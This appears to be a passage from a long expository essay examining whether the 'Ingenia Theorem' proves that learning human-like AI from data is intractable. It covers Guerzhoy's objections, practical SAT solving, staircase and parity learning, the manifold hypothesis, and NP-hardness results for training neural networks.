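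A defender could instead idealise, as van Rooij and colleagues do when they consider what people can do in principle. An ideal person with unlimited time and paper would have some behaviour at every n. But Dr. Ingenia's data record what people may actually do, and nobody can collect data from an ideal person. A defender could also imagine a series of ever larger minds, but would then need a theory of what makes a larger mind human-like. The family might be hard to learn under one of these definitions and easy under another.

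Complexity theory is still relevant to real systems. The forum post *10 quick takes about AGI* comes close to denying this, on the grounds that complexity results are mainly about the limiting behaviour of deterministic, fully general solutions. But the Ingenia Theorem also covers randomised methods, and cryptographers use growth rates to choose the length of real keys. They can do so because they have defined the family of problems exactly and know how the best attacks perform at practical sizes, but nobody has that information about human behaviour.

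The distinction between a family and one of its members also weakens an argument in Guerzhoy's taxonomy. He addresses people who think that the mind is physical and that no physical process could tractably produce human-level language. Because the Earth did produce creatures with human-level language, he thinks such people must accept either that P = NP or that an exponentially unlikely event took place, and he finds doubting P ≠ NP more reasonable. But the general problem could be hard and the Earth's instance of it easy, as his own SAT example illustrates. Van Rooij and colleagues can also answer that evolution solved a different problem from Dr. Ingenia's, because it did not work from samples of human behaviour.

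### The claimed lower bound

Van Rooij and colleagues write that their idealised conditions let them derive a "reliable lower-bound" on the complexity of building human-like AI from human data. This bound holds only if the idealised problem, AI-by-Learning, is no harder than the real one, meaning that a fast method for the real problem would yield a fast method for AI-by-Learning.

AI-by-Learning requires a method to succeed on all distributions, but a method that learns from messy records of human behaviour might be useless on others. Nobody has shown that Dr. Ingenia's five advantages outweigh this requirement, so, as Guerzhoy objects, the result does not bound the difficulty of the real problem.

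The brightness task shows how far such a bound can be from the computation a particular task requires. By the same reasoning, an engineer with all five of Dr. Ingenia's advantages would need an astronomical amount of computation to learn to tell bright photographs from dark ones, because a method that worked for every distribution would be intractable. In fact, the engineer needs only some arithmetic on a few hundred photographs.

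Part of the paper's reasoning still holds. If D is the human distribution throughout, a real engineer has a harder job than Dr. Ingenia. So if learning from perfect human data were intractable, the real task would be too. But the paper does not prove that learning from perfect human data is intractable.

### Defining "human-like"

Guerzhoy considers how one might supply that step, without claiming that it can be done. One requirement is a mathematical definition of human behaviour. The reduction from three-colouring could use made-up strings with labels, but in a reduction for human behaviour the strings would have to represent situations and the labels what people do in them. Nobody can prove that a construction does this without a precise account of human behaviour, although Guerzhoy allows that someone might be able to check it empirically.

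No such account is in sight. In his taxonomy he suggests that human-level language might mean output that people, including experts, cannot distinguish from a person's in any setting, including conversation. That may be a workable test, but it does not describe human behaviour in a form that a proof could use. He thinks most attempts to turn sceptical arguments into proofs fail either because cognitive science is not developed enough or because worst-case results do not show what happens in typical cases.

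A complete theory of the mind may not be necessary. It would be enough to show that human behaviour contains some hard structure, as 3-SAT does and 2-SAT does not. This is close to the analysis that van Rooij and colleagues recommend to cognitive scientists, except that it would have to cover the resources needed to learn a capacity as well as those needed to compute it.

### Is human behaviour close to arbitrary?

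A defender might argue that no definition is needed because human behaviour is so varied that it might as well be arbitrary. The theorem covers only distributions that a fast program can sample from, and according to Guerzhoy, both the paper and a post by van Rooij on X imply that this restriction matters.

Restricting the theorem to distributions that fast programs can sample from does make it stronger. As Blanc, Koch and colleagues point out, the standard PAC model allows any distribution of inputs, so a hardness proof may depend on one that no fast process could generate. Such a proof would be a poor guide to the world, since nobody could collect the examples. If human thinking is tractable, as van Rooij holds, and the situations people meet also come from a fast process, then H is one of the distributions that fast programs can sample from. A theorem about those distributions is more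 relevant to H than one about all distributions.

But the class is still enormous, since a fast program can type random letters, or pick photographs from a folder and label them by brightness. Guerzhoy gives the example of a distribution in which ungrammatical strings are common, which a fast program can produce but people do not. Human behaviour has a lot of structure that the class as a whole lacks. Images of natural scenes have regularities at every scale, for instance, and people who play chess mostly make legal moves.

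He says the paper does not prove that human behaviour is "almost" arbitrary, and that such a proof would be highly interesting. Everyday experience counts against the idea. People finish each other's sentences and guess fairly well what a friend will order for lunch, which they could not do if behaviour had no pattern to learn.

Guerzhoy adds that any real learner has an inductive bias, which might suit human behaviour. The no-free-lunch theorems imply that no model is better than another on an arbitrary problem, but for any particular computable function a good model exists. Perhaps nobody will ever find the right bias for human behaviour, but he knows of no proof that finding it is impossible.

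### People who run algorithms

Another possible repair to the proof relies on people's ability to follow instructions. With pen and paper, a person can do long division, compute a parity function or encrypt a message. If people can execute any algorithm, records of their behavior contain inputs and outputs of every algorithm, including some that no fast method can learn. The most likely examples are hash functions and ciphers, whose designers try to make the output unpredictable.

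Guerzhoy doubts that people execute arbitrary algorithms. They may execute only algorithms that somebody has already written down, or similar ones. If the training data included Python code for each of these algorithms, learning would probably be tractable. He concedes that nobody has written code that behaves like a person in general, or shown that such code is possible.

He also points out that people have limited working memory, so they would usually work on paper. Learning may become much easier if the data include what they write. Suppose someone computes a parity function, which gives whether the number of 1s among certain bits of a 100-bit string is odd or even, by going through the string and writing down the answer so far after each bit. Each time a bit is 1, the notes show whether the function counts that bit. After 14 random examples, the chance that some bit has never been 1 is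 below 1%, so a learner who sees the notes almost certainly knows the whole rule. Without them, the learner needs at least 100 examples and has to solve a set of simultaneous equations.

Guerzhoy argues that leaving the notes out may make the learning problem unnatural. If a person encrypts messages with a one-time pad, a secret random key used only once, no learner can predict the encrypted text without the pad. This is true but uninteresting, since anyone can make a task unlearnable by choosing which data to withhold. To repair the proof by leaving the notes out, one must show that the unlearnable part of human behaviour is worth learning.

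This repair faces a further difficulty because the paper sets a low bar for success, which a program has to clear only on average over all situations. Suppose that in one situation in a hundred people execute an algorithm that nobody can learn, and that a program fails in all of these but is human-like in 90% of the rest. It is then human-like about 89% of the time overall, far above the bar. A small amount of unlearnable behaviour therefore cannot make AI-by-Learning hard, and the defender would have to show that nearly all human behaviour is unlearnable or else set a higher bar. Although the low bar makes the theorem stronger for arbitrary D, it makes hardness much more difficult to prove when D is human.

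### The authors' side

Van Rooij and colleagues do not appear to have published a reply to Guerzhoy, but their paper partly answers him on inductive bias. Condition (c) lets Dr. Ingenia use any method, with any bias, so a clever choice of architecture does not escape the theorem. Guerzhoy accepts that bias is not directly an issue in the proof. But the theorem guarantees only that each method fails on some distribution, and a method with a bias that suits people could fail only on distributions that nobody cares about.

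Van Rooij and her colleagues have also stated the result more cautiously. In a talk reported by Neerlandistiek (2024), a Dutch website about language and literature, they presented learning a model of human cognition from examples as NP-hard "without additional assumptions on the class of models". This is much easier to defend than the abstract, in which they call creating such systems "intrinsically computationally intractable", because engineers routinely make additional assumptions, for example by choosing an architecture. To meet Guerzhoy's objection, which concerns the data rather than the models, the qualification would also need the words "or on the distribution".

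The remaining defence is empirical. Van Rooij and colleagues cite AI systems that failed rigorous tests of human-likeness, as they say the theorem predicts. Such failures would provide evidence about H that the proof does not, but they would also be expected if human behaviour were learnable and engineers had so far learned it imperfectly. To favour intractability, the tests would have to show that systems do no better than chance at choosing human-like behaviour, or that progress stops as situations get longer. The failures they cite are less drastic departures from human performance.

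## The view that real data are easier than the worst case

The gap in the proof leaves open whether human behaviour is hard or easy to learn. Many people in machine learning would bet that it is easy, because they think hardness proofs depend on contrived examples that rarely occur in the real world. Their best precedent is SAT, a puzzle-solving problem that is not directly about learning.

### SAT in practice

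Engineers routinely turn questions about hardware and software into SAT puzzles, for example whether a chip can ever reach a forbidden state. SAT is NP-complete, yet Li, Chung and colleagues (2021), in *On the Hierarchical Community Structure of Practical Boolean Formulas*, report that modern solvers easily handle industrial puzzles with tens of millions of variables and conditions. With ten million variables, the number of ways to choose true and false has about three million digits. (One of the researchers, Antonina Kolokolova, is also a co-author of the paper that contains the Ingenia Theorem.)

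A modern solver guesses values for some variables and follows the consequences, much as one would with a 2-SAT puzzle. When it reaches a contradiction, it finds the guesses that caused it and adds a condition that forbids that combination. If only two guesses out of fifty mattered, the new condition rules out a quarter of all possible combinations of values. Computer scientists call this conflict-driven clause learning (CDCL). It still takes exponential time in the worst case.

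A problem that no algorithm solves in general can still be manageable on the cases people care about. In *Why Code, Why Now*, Zhao (2026) points to a 2025 software-verification competition in which automated tools determined whether each of 2,057 benchmark programs halts. The sample probably leans towards easy programs, since a benchmark can only score a program if someone can establish whether it halts.

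But industrial puzzles are not all easy. In *Understanding CDCL Solvers via Scalability Studies and Proofdoors*, Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026) tested a solver on 766 families of puzzles from hardware checking. The puzzles in each family check the same design over 1 step, 2 steps and so on up to 100, so they get steadily larger. Solving time appeared to grow linearly in 333 families, polynomially but faster than linearly in 268, and exponentially in 148, about a fifth of the total. The other 17 fitted no clear pattern. The exact counts might change, because the researchers had switched off some of the solver's usual speed-ups and 100 steps is a short range for telling growth curves apart.

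Researchers have spent decades looking for the structure that separates easy puzzles from hard ones. Li and colleagues measured how the variables of 10,869 puzzles cluster into groups and subgroups, which they could do without solving the puzzles. Their predictions from these measurements accounted for 83% of the variation in solving times. But their collection mixed industrial puzzles with random and cryptographic ones, so part of this success may come from telling the kinds apart. Zhang and colleagues found strong clustering in both the linear and the exponential hardware families.

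Clustering also can't guarantee that a puzzle is easy. SAT remains NP-hard when restricted to puzzles with good clustering, according to *On the Hardness of SAT with Community Structure* (2016). This is to be expected, because any hard puzzle can be turned into one with almost perfect clustering by combining a hundred copies that share no variables. Solving the combined puzzle still requires solving the original.

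Zhang and colleagues had more success with a measure based on how the solver reasons. The solver tends to work through one part of a puzzle, summarize what that part implies for the rest, and move on. The sequence of summaries is called a "proofdoor". The summaries were usually short in the linear families but grew exponentially in the exponential families. Scrambling an easy puzzle made the summaries longer and slowed the solver, although the underlying problem was the same. So whether a puzzle is easy depends partly on whether its presentation suits the solver.

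### What the No Free Lunch theorem rules out

People often cite the No Free Lunch theorem as a reason to think that general learning is impossible. David Wolpert proved a version of it in 1996. A learner sees the labels, each 0 or 1, of some inputs from a finite set and predicts the labels of the others. Averaged over all possible labellings with equal weight, every learner mislabels exactly half of the inputs it has not seen.

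The proof pairs each labelling with one that differs from it only on a given unseen input. The learner sees the same data under both labellings, so it makes the same prediction, which is right for one and wrong for the other. For example, if a learner has seen six of the eight three-bit strings, all labelled 1, four labellings still fit the data. One of them labels every string 1, but all four count equally in the theorem.

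The theorem holds even for learners with unlimited computing time, but it depends on weighting all labellings equally. A learner can escape its limit by doing badly on labellings that never come up. Suppose the inputs are 20 bits long, so that there are about a million inputs and 2^1,048,576 labellings. Programs of 1,000 bits or less produce fewer than 2^1,001 of these labellings. By the bound in the first section, a learner that considers only those programs needs about 70,000 examples for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence, if one of them produces the true labelling. Averaged over all labellings, it does no better than any other learner, but nearly all the labellings that these programs don't produce look random.

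This deals with the shortage of data, but searching all those programs would take too long, so an optimist needs a bias that a fast learning algorithm can use.

A general preference for short, fast programs would be enough for learning in the previous section's imaginary world, where typical instances of NP problems are easy. Hirahara and Nanashima (2025) showed in *Complexity-Theoretic Inductive Inference* that a single fast method would then work for every distribution that a small, fast program can sample from. But they also point out that any method this general could be used to break one-way functions. If cryptography is secure, a fast learner must therefore rely on some narrower structure in its data.

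Guerzhoy argues that whether induction works is a contingent fact about the universe, so anyone who says it must fail here needs evidence about our universe. The same applies to anyone who says it will succeed.

### Targets with steps

One kind of helpful structure is a target that a learner can discover gradually. Abbe, Boix-Adsera and colleagues (2021), in *The staircase property*, compared two functions of 30 random bits, each bit written as +1 or −1. In this notation the parity of several bits is their product. One function was the product of the first ten bits. The other was a "staircase" that adds up products of increasing length:

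> x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂…x₁₀

The same five-layer network with the same training settings learned the staircase almost perfectly and learned nothing useful about the single product.

Gradient descent, the usual way of training networks, makes many small changes that each reduce the error. With the single product, a guess based on even nine of the ten bits is right exactly half the time, so the error doesn't fall until the learner has found all ten. There are about 30 million sets of ten bits to choose from.

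In the staircase, x₁ on its own predicts part of the label and no other single bit does, so a learner can find it by checking 30 bits. It can then find x₁x₂ by trying the product of x₁ with each of the 29 remaining bits. Finding the whole staircase this way takes 255 checks. Abbe and colleagues tracked the network during training and saw it learn the products from shortest to longest.

They proved a general version for sums of products in which every product of two or more bits contains another product in the sum with exactly one bit fewer. If the sum has s terms and their coefficients are all between 1/M and M in absolute value, a network can learn it in time polynomial in n, s and M. The proof assumes uniformly random inputs and an unusual network, trained one layer at a time. The experiment used more standard training, which suggests the effect does not depend on those details.

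Abbe and colleagues hope that staircases capture something about natural data. For example, a network might recognise a car by first learning to detect doors and wheels. They cite experiments on real data sets in which simple networks first fit a linear rule, then gradually refine it, as one would expect of data with low steps. But a network may learn simple approximations first on almost any task, including one whose upper steps are missing. Abbe and colleagues conjecture that ordinary networks cannot learn some staircases without their lower steps, even though another efficient algorithm can. Nobody has written human behaviour as a sum of products and checked whether any steps are missing.

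### Examples that show the working

The staircase label is the sum of the intermediate results that someone would write down while computing a parity by hand. Learning is even easier when the learner sees those results separately. The previous section described this for clean data, and it also holds for noisy parity.

Suppose the rule concerns 1,000 bits, and each running answer, like the final answer, has a one-in-ten chance of being miscopied. If the learner sees only final answers, the crude method from the first section needs about 10⁴⁶ tries. If it also sees the running answers, it can test each bit separately. To test bit 7, for example, it takes examples where bit 7 is 1 and compares the running answers just before and just after that bit. These should usually differ if the rule counts the bit and agree if it doesn't.

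A comparison is wrong only when exactly one of its two notes was miscopied, which happens 18% of the time. A majority vote over 57 comparisons is then wrong less than once in 100,000 times. About 200 examples are enough to determine all 1,000 bits with 99% confidence, which takes roughly 100,000 comparisons. The method succeeds using only averages over the data, so Kearns's proof that learners limited to averages cannot learn parity does not apply here.

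The same reasoning covers other computations, provided that each step is easy to learn. If a computation has T steps and the learner gets each one wrong with probability at most ε/T when the earlier notes are right, its chance of making any mistake is at most ε. Guaranteeing 99% overall accuracy this way over 1,000 steps requires each step to be right 99.999% of the time, so long computations need very high accuracy at each step even when the steps are simple.

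Developers of language models use this idea when they train models on worked solutions, often called chains of thought, or reward them for correct intermediate steps. Zhao argues that such rewards restore information lost by grading only the final answer.

Dr. Ingenia may not have to do without the notes. Writing a line of working is itself a behaviour, in a situation that includes the lines already on the page, so a full record of human behaviour would contain it. But people leave no notes when they recognise a voice or choose a word. The data then contain only the situation and the result, so the argument from intermediate steps doesn't show that such behaviour is easier to learn.

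### Low-dimensional data

Another common explanation for the success of machine learning is that real data vary in only a few ways. A 28-by-28-pixel picture of a handwritten digit is a list of 784 numbers, but most such lists look like static. Digits vary in slant, thickness, proportions and so on, so one can picture them as lying on a surface with far fewer than 784 dimensions. The manifold hypothesis is the claim that natural data generally lie on or near such a surface, which mathematicians call a manifold.

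Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024), in *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, studied learning a neural network of modest size and depth when its inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface. They found that learning is tractable if a polynomial number of examples can cover the surface, so that almost every new input lies close to one of them. The learner can then copy the answer of the nearest example, because the network's output cannot change very fast as its input moves.

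Learning can be exponentially hard even when the data have low dimension. Kiani and colleagues proved this by constructing data that lie on a curve, which has only one dimension. The curve winds through a cube with n dimensions, passing close to exponentially many corners. In three dimensions, such a curve could visit 000, 001, 011, 010, 110, 111, 101 and 100, changing one bit at a time. A cube with 100 dimensions has 2¹⁰⁰ corners. Points drawn from the curve look much like random bit strings, so learning a parity function on them is about as hard as on random strings. The main proof covers learners limited to averages, and a second proof, which relies on cryptographic assumptions, covers all fast learners.

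Requiring the curve to be smooth does not help much. Even when the researchers limited how sharply it could bend and how close its folds could come to each other, learning could still be hard unless the minimum distance between folds grew at least as fast as √n, the length of the cube's diagonal. If that distance grows faster than √n, the cube has no room for a very long curve, and learning becomes tractable.

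Real images seem to fall between the two cases. Kiani and colleagues estimated about 66 dimensions for pictures of the digit 1 and 120 for the digit 2. For same-sized pictures of different kinds of clothing, the estimates ranged from 125 to 596. They think such varied data may belong to a middle regime, where nobody has proved that learning is either tractable or hard.

The covering argument is a poor explanation for networks' success even on the digits. Halving the gaps between examples on a 66-dimensional surface takes about 2⁶⁶ times as many examples, or 70 billion billion, yet networks learn to read digits from tens of thousands. The networks must be using some further structure. Zhao acknowledges the hardness result but says that practical distributions usually meet the constraints that make learning feasible, a stronger claim than Kiani and colleagues make. Kiani and colleagues also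 note that language is discrete and so does not fit the geometric picture directly, and much of human behaviour is language.

### Predicting what will be learnable

Most of the evidence for the optimistic view comes from tasks that machines have already learned. After a network succeeds, one can nearly always find some structure in the data to credit. The view would be much stronger if someone could measure a property of new natural data sets and correctly predict from it whether a fast learner would succeed.

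The dimension estimates don't meet this standard. Kiani and colleagues obtained them from diffusion models, networks already trained to generate such images, and the estimates put the data in the regime where the theory makes no prediction.

Zhao makes a more direct attempt by asking why machine learning has done so well at writing computer code, even though one wrong character can break a program. Zhao answers that code gives a learner unusually rich feedback. Its syntax rules are strict, a type error points to a particular line, and a well-written function does the same thing wherever a programmer reuses it. Zhao doubts that the amount of data explains the success, because there is even more ordinary text than code, and programs that learn by playing games against themselves can generate unlimited data.

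Zhao generalises this into five levels of feedback and predicts that tasks at higher levels will improve more reliably as developers train larger models on more data.

| Level | Feedback | Examples | Predicted effect of scaling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | Deciding whether any program halts | No progress |
| 1 | The target shifts in response to the learner | Gaming a ranking algorithm | Unstable |
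| 2 | Noisy | Image classification, spam detection | Depends on the data |
| 3 | Evidence can refute a rule but never confirm it | Learning a formal language from valid strings | Improves without confirmation |
| 4 | Every answer can be checked at once | Compiling code, checking formal proofs | Predictable |

One can assign a task to a level from its specification, before training anything, by asking whether any evidence could distinguish the competing rules, whether the data stay the same as the learner changes, whether the evidence can confirm as well as refute, and whether a checker can settle each answer immediately. Zhao says the scheme would be undermined if tasks systematically scaled in the wrong order when model design and data volume were held equal. So far the supporting examples are mainly already known successes, such as code and board games.

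The scheme also leaves out the computational difficulty that intractability arguments are about. Noisy parity belongs at level 2, alongside spam detection, because its rules are statistically distinguishable and each example is noisy, but nobody knows a fast way to learn it. A cipher with a fixed secret key rates even better, at level 4, because the rule never changes and anyone with the encryption device can check a prediction immediately. Zhao acknowledges that a standard cipher is probably not learnable in polynomial time, and that being able to check an answer does not mean being able to find it, but none of the four questions would reveal the problem in advance. Dr. Ingenia's task would probably belong at level 3, since the data show what people do but include no labelled examples of what they would not do. We can infer little from that level about how much computation the task needs.

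Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, do take computation into account. They define epiplexity as the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data, as opposed to detail that it can only treat as random. One can estimate it roughly by training a network on the data, plotting its prediction error over time, and measuring the area between the curve and its final level. Random letters give almost no area because the error hardly falls. Very repetitive data also give little because the error falls almost at once. Data with a lot of learnable structure give a large area because the network keeps improving for a long time.

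Finzi and colleagues report that these estimates differ between kinds of data and track how well the trained models do on other tasks, which could help developers choose training data. But the estimate comes from training, so it can't be used to predict whether a network will learn something. A flat curve is also ambiguous. A good pseudorandom generator is a short program whose output no fast algorithm can distinguish from random data, so its output gives the same flat curve as true noise. To apply the measure to human behaviour, someone would have to train a network on records of it and see how far the error falls.

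## Whether training hardness disappears with larger models

The difficulty of a learning problem depends on which answers the learner may give as well as on the data. Engineers usually train neural networks with far more weights (adjustable numbers) than the task seems to need, and a common objection to intractability results is that they apply only to networks with no extra weights. This is true of the oldest results about training, and the Ingenia Theorem has a similar limitation.

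### Training a network with three nodes

In the late 1980s Stephen Judd proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether a given network has weights that label every example in a given set correctly. The problem stays NP-complete even if the network has to label only two-thirds of the examples correctly. But the networks in his proof had irregular connections, and their number of hidden nodes (those between the inputs and the output) grew with the number of inputs. In *Training a 3-Node Neural Network is NP-Complete*, Blum and Rivest proved that exact training is also NP-complete for a regular network with only two hidden nodes and one output node.

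Their network has n inputs, each 0 or 1, which feed two hidden nodes, which feed one output node. Each node outputs +1 if the weighted sum of its inputs exceeds a threshold and −1 otherwise.

The proof is a reduction from a puzzle called set splitting. Given some items and a collection of sets of them, the puzzle is to divide the items into two groups so that no set lies entirely in one group. If the items are 1, 2 and 3 and the sets are {1, 2} and {2, 3}, putting 1 and 3 in one group and 2 in the other solves it. The reduction turns this puzzle into six examples:

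- The string 000 is positive.
- For each item, the string with a single 1 in that item's position is negative (100, 010 and 001).
- For each set, the string with 1s in its members' positions is positive (110 and 011).

Assume for now that the output node gives +1 only if both hidden nodes do. Then a solution to the puzzle gives weights that fit the data. Each hidden node corresponds to one group, with a weight of −1 for items in the group, n for the others, and a threshold of −½. In the example, the first node has weights (−1, 3, −1) and the second (3, −1, 3). The string 100 totals −1 at the first node, which is below the threshold, so the network labels it negative. The string 110 totals 2 at both nodes, so the network labels it positive. The network labels every set's string positive because the set has a member outside each group, and that member's weight of n outweighs any −1s.

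Conversely, weights that fit the examples yield a solution. Each item's string is negative, so at least one hidden node gives −1 on it, and the item can go into that node's group. Suppose items 1 and 2 both went into the first node's group. The strings 100 and 010 would then each total no more than that node's threshold. The threshold must be below zero, because 000 totals zero and has to exceed it. The total for 110 is the sum of the totals for 100 and 010, so it would also be below the threshold, and the network would wrongly label 110 negative.

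The output node could also give +1 if either hidden node does. To prevent this, Blum and Rivest add three inputs and six examples, all with 0s in the original positions. In the new positions, 101 and 011 are positive, while 100, 010, 001 and 111 are negative. Each hidden node divides the input space with a plane, so if either node were enough for a +1, at least one of the two planes would have to separate each positive string from all the negatives. But the midpoint between the positives 000 and 101 is also the midpoint between the negatives 100 and 001, so no plane can separate both of those positives from all the negatives. The same is true of the other two pairs among 000, 101 and 011, so two planes cannot separate all three. An output node that requires both hidden nodes to give +1 can still fit the new examples.

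So a fast method that always found weights fitting every training example, when such weights exist, would solve set splitting quickly, which most theorists think is impossible. Adding nodes does not automatically make training easier. Blum and Rivest also report a proof of hardness for networks with even n² hidden nodes, if the output node gives +1 only when all the hidden nodes do.

Later work covered more realistic networks. Blum and Rivest's nodes jump from −1 to +1, but the usual training methods need nodes that respond continuously. In *On the Complexity of Training Neural Networks with Continuous Activation Functions* (1995), DasGupta, Siegelmann and Sontag proved hardness for a three-node network with one type of continuous response. They also observed that training this network takes only polynomial time if the number of inputs is constant. That result depends on keeping the network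 small, since Vincent Froese and Christoph Hertrich proved in 2023 that training is NP-hard even with two inputs if the number of hidden nodes can grow.

Finding the best possible weights for a neural network may be harder than any problem in NP. Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues (2022), in *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is existsR-Complete*, showed that for a fully connected two-layer network, this problem is equivalent to finding real roots of a polynomial with integer coefficients. Such problems belong to a class called ∃R, which contains all of NP and which theorists suspect is larger.

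All these results concern a network whose design is fixed in advance. Blum and Rivest noted that a different network, or a different way of presenting the inputs, might make the same examples easy to fit, and they gave a case where this happens. Exact training is also NP-complete for a network whose output node gives +1 when its two hidden nodes disagree, if inputs may take three values. The hidden nodes disagree exactly when the product of their totals, each measured from its threshold, is negative. That product expands into a weighted sum of the inputs and of products of two inputs. A single node that receives those products as extra inputs can therefore fit the same data, and linear programming, a standard technique for satisfying many linear conditions at once, finds its weights in polynomial time. With 100 original inputs, the single node needs just over 5,000 inputs.

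### A rule that is easier to learn in a larger form

A learner is proper if it must output a rule of the same form as the target, and improper if it may output any rule that a computer can evaluate efficiently. The standard example is the rule "A or B or C" from the first section, where each part is a list of conditions on single bits, known as a 3-term DNF (disjunctive normal form) formula. The reduction from three-colouring shows that learning these rules properly is NP-hard, but an improper learner can learn them efficiently by rewriting them in another form.

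Take the rule "bits 1 and 2 are on, or bit 3 is on, or bit 4 is on and bit 5 is off". It holds exactly when all four of these clauses hold:

- Bit 1, 3 or 4 is on.
- Bit 1 or 3 is on, or bit 5 is off.
- Bit 2, 3 or 4 is on.
- Bit 2 or 3 is on, or bit 5 is off.

Each clause takes one condition from each part of the rule. The same method turns every 3-term DNF formula into a 3-CNF (conjunctive normal form) formula, which is a list of clauses that must all hold, each with at most three conditions.

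With n bits there are 2n possible conditions, so there are (2n)³ ways to fill the three places in a clause. For n = 100 that is 8 million, or about 1.35 million if clauses that differ only in order count once. The learner starts with the whole list and deletes every clause that a positive example breaks. In the example, the positive string 11000 breaks the clause "bit 3, 4 or 5 is on", so the learner deletes it. No positive example breaks any of the four true clauses, so they all stay on the list. The learner can go wrong only by rejecting a positive string that breaks a surplus clause still on the list, and a clause that many positive strings break will not stay there for long.

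The larger form needs more data. Each of the 100 bits can be on, off or unmentioned in each of the three parts, so there are at most 3³⁰⁰ formulas of the original kind. By the bound in the first section, about 33,000 examples are enough for 99% accuracy with 99% confidence. The improper learner, which uses clauses, chooses among 2 to the power of 1.35 million possible lists, so its guarantee takes about 94 million examples, or about 2,800 times as many. Checking every clause against every example would take about a day and a half at a billion checks a second, while trying all the formulas of the original kind would mean going through about 10¹⁴³ candidates, which is infeasible.

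This does not provide a fast way to solve three-colouring. When the learner receives the strings that the reduction makes from a colouring puzzle, the clauses "bit i or bit j is on", one for each line between points i and j, fit all of them whether or not a valid colouring exists. The string for a point contains a single 0, so it satisfies every clause, and the string for a line has 0s in both of that line's positions, so it violates that line's clause. The learner therefore always finds a formula that fits, and its success does not show whether a valid colouring exists. The NP-hard problem was finding a rule with only three parts.

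### Networks with room to spare

In 2014 Roi Livni, Shai Shalev-Shwartz and Ohad Shamir used one neural network to label some data, then trained other networks on those labels. Networks the same size as the first tended to get stuck, while larger ones reached a low error more easily.

They also explained why a sufficiently large network is easy to fit. Suppose there are 1,000 examples and 1,000 hidden nodes, and the weights leading into the hidden nodes are random. For each example, a weighted sum of the 1,000 hidden node outputs has to equal the label, which gives 1,000 equations in 1,000 unknown output weights. Unless the random weights are unlucky, Gaussian elimination solves the equations in about a billion steps, whatever the labels are.

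The last clause is the weak point, because a method that can fit any labels can also fit meaningless ones. In 2017 Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues trained standard image-recognition networks on 50,000 pictures with randomly assigned labels. The networks learned the training labels almost perfectly, but did no better than chance on new pictures. So making a network larger can make the examples easier to fit without making new ones easier to predict. The same is true of the parity experiment in the previous section, where a large enough network can memorise any set of parity examples, but this does not help it label a new string.

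The same networks, trained in the same way, predict well when the labels are real. Sample-size bounds based on the number of weights cannot explain this, since the number is the same in both cases. Arpit and colleagues (2017) found that networks trained on real data learn simple patterns before they memorise individual examples. Later experiments showed that test error can rise as a network approaches the size needed to fit all its training examples, then fall as it grows further. The explanation must involve which of the many perfect fits the training method tends to find, and whether that tendency suits the data.

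Theorists have proved that ordinary training fits the examples when the network is very wide. Simon Du and colleagues (2018) proved this for networks whose width grows as the sixth power of the number of examples, or about 10¹⁸ hidden nodes for 1,000 examples, ignoring other factors. Later proofs required only a single layer about as wide as the number of examples.

Many of these proofs work because each weight in a very wide network barely has to move from its random starting value. The hidden nodes then act as fixed features, and training only decides how to combine them. This approach fails on most parity functions. There are 2¹⁰⁰ parity functions of 100 bits, and no two of them are correlated on random inputs. A billion fixed features can capture at most a billion independent directions, so for nearly every parity function even their best combination predicts almost nothing. Chizat, Oyallon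 and Bach (2019) also found that image networks perform worse when trained in this regime, and doubted that it explains the success of deep learning. More recent theory, such as the staircase analysis by Abbe and colleagues, therefore concentrates on networks that change their features during training, though its results cover only particular kinds of target function.

The 3-CNF learner also uses a fixed set of features, its 1.35 million clauses. It succeeds because somebody proved in advance that the right rule is a combination of those clauses. Nobody has a comparable list of features for human behaviour.

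### How much extra size Hirahara's theorem covers

Unlike Blum and Rivest's result, the Ingenia Theorem does not depend on a fixed network design, because van Rooij and colleagues let Dr. Ingenia use any kind of program. But they limit the program to K bits. Their hardness proof relies on a theorem by Hirahara, who describes learning efficient programs as falling between proper and improper learning.

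His theorem allows for somewhat larger programs. In the perfect case, a program of s bits always gives the right label. In the chance case, no program of up to s × n^ε bits does noticeably better than a coin toss, where n is the length of the input and ε is 1/(log log n)^c for a constant c that he does not specify. The factor n^ε grows with n, but more slowly than any fixed power of n, such as √n. For a page of text, or 24,000 bits, it is about 14 if c is 1 and about 2 if c is 2 (logarithms to base 2).

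Van Rooij and colleagues' version applies the same limit k in both cases, which is enough for their proof. Keeping Hirahara's factor would make their theorem slightly stronger. Dr. Ingenia's problem would still be NP-hard even if a K-bit program were certain to exist and she could return a program K × n^ε bits long.

The factor comes from secret sharing, a cryptographic technique that Hirahara uses to build his hard instances. Suppose four people each hold a share of a secret, and a group can recover it if the group includes person 1 or 2, person 3 or 4, and person 2 or 4. The smallest such groups have two members, for example 2 and 4. For complicated rules of this kind, finding the smallest group is NP-hard, and so is finding one whose size is within a factor of about n^ε of the smallest.

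Hirahara turns this into a learning problem. To make an example, he picks a random bit as the label, divides it into shares, masks each share with a key, and writes all the masked shares into the input. Each key is a long string of random bits that stays the same in every example. If keys are 1,000 bits long, a program that contains keys 2 and 4 can unmask two shares and work out the label, so it needs only a little over 2,000 bits. Random keys cannot be compressed, so a program's length limits how many keys it can contain. Finding the shortest program therefore amounts to finding the smallest group.

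A program with room for all four keys avoids the puzzle, because everyone together can always recover the secret. About 4,000 bits are therefore enough whether the smallest group is large or small. Gaussian elimination can also find a working program quickly, since the parity function it finds takes at most n bits to write down. A learner that may return a program of n bits, plus a fixed amount for the code, therefore succeeds on every instance in Hirahara's perfect case. This doesn't solve the NP-hard problem, because the learner can also succeed in the chance case, so its success doesn't tell the two cases apart.

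As stated, the Ingenia Theorem does not rule out a learner whose program is allowed to be much larger than the smallest one that works. This is true even if the learner has to succeed on every distribution, so the point is separate from Guerzhoy's objection about the distribution.

### Whether a better proof could close the gap

There is a known obstacle to extending the theorem to learners that can use much larger models. In 2008 Benny Applebaum, Boaz Barak and David Xiao studied reductions that fix all their queries to the learner before receiving any answers. They showed that such reductions cannot prove improper learning NP-hard unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses, which would surprise complexity theorists almost as much as P = NP. The reduction in the Ingenia Theorem is of this kind, so a version for learners with no limit on model size would need a different kind of proof.

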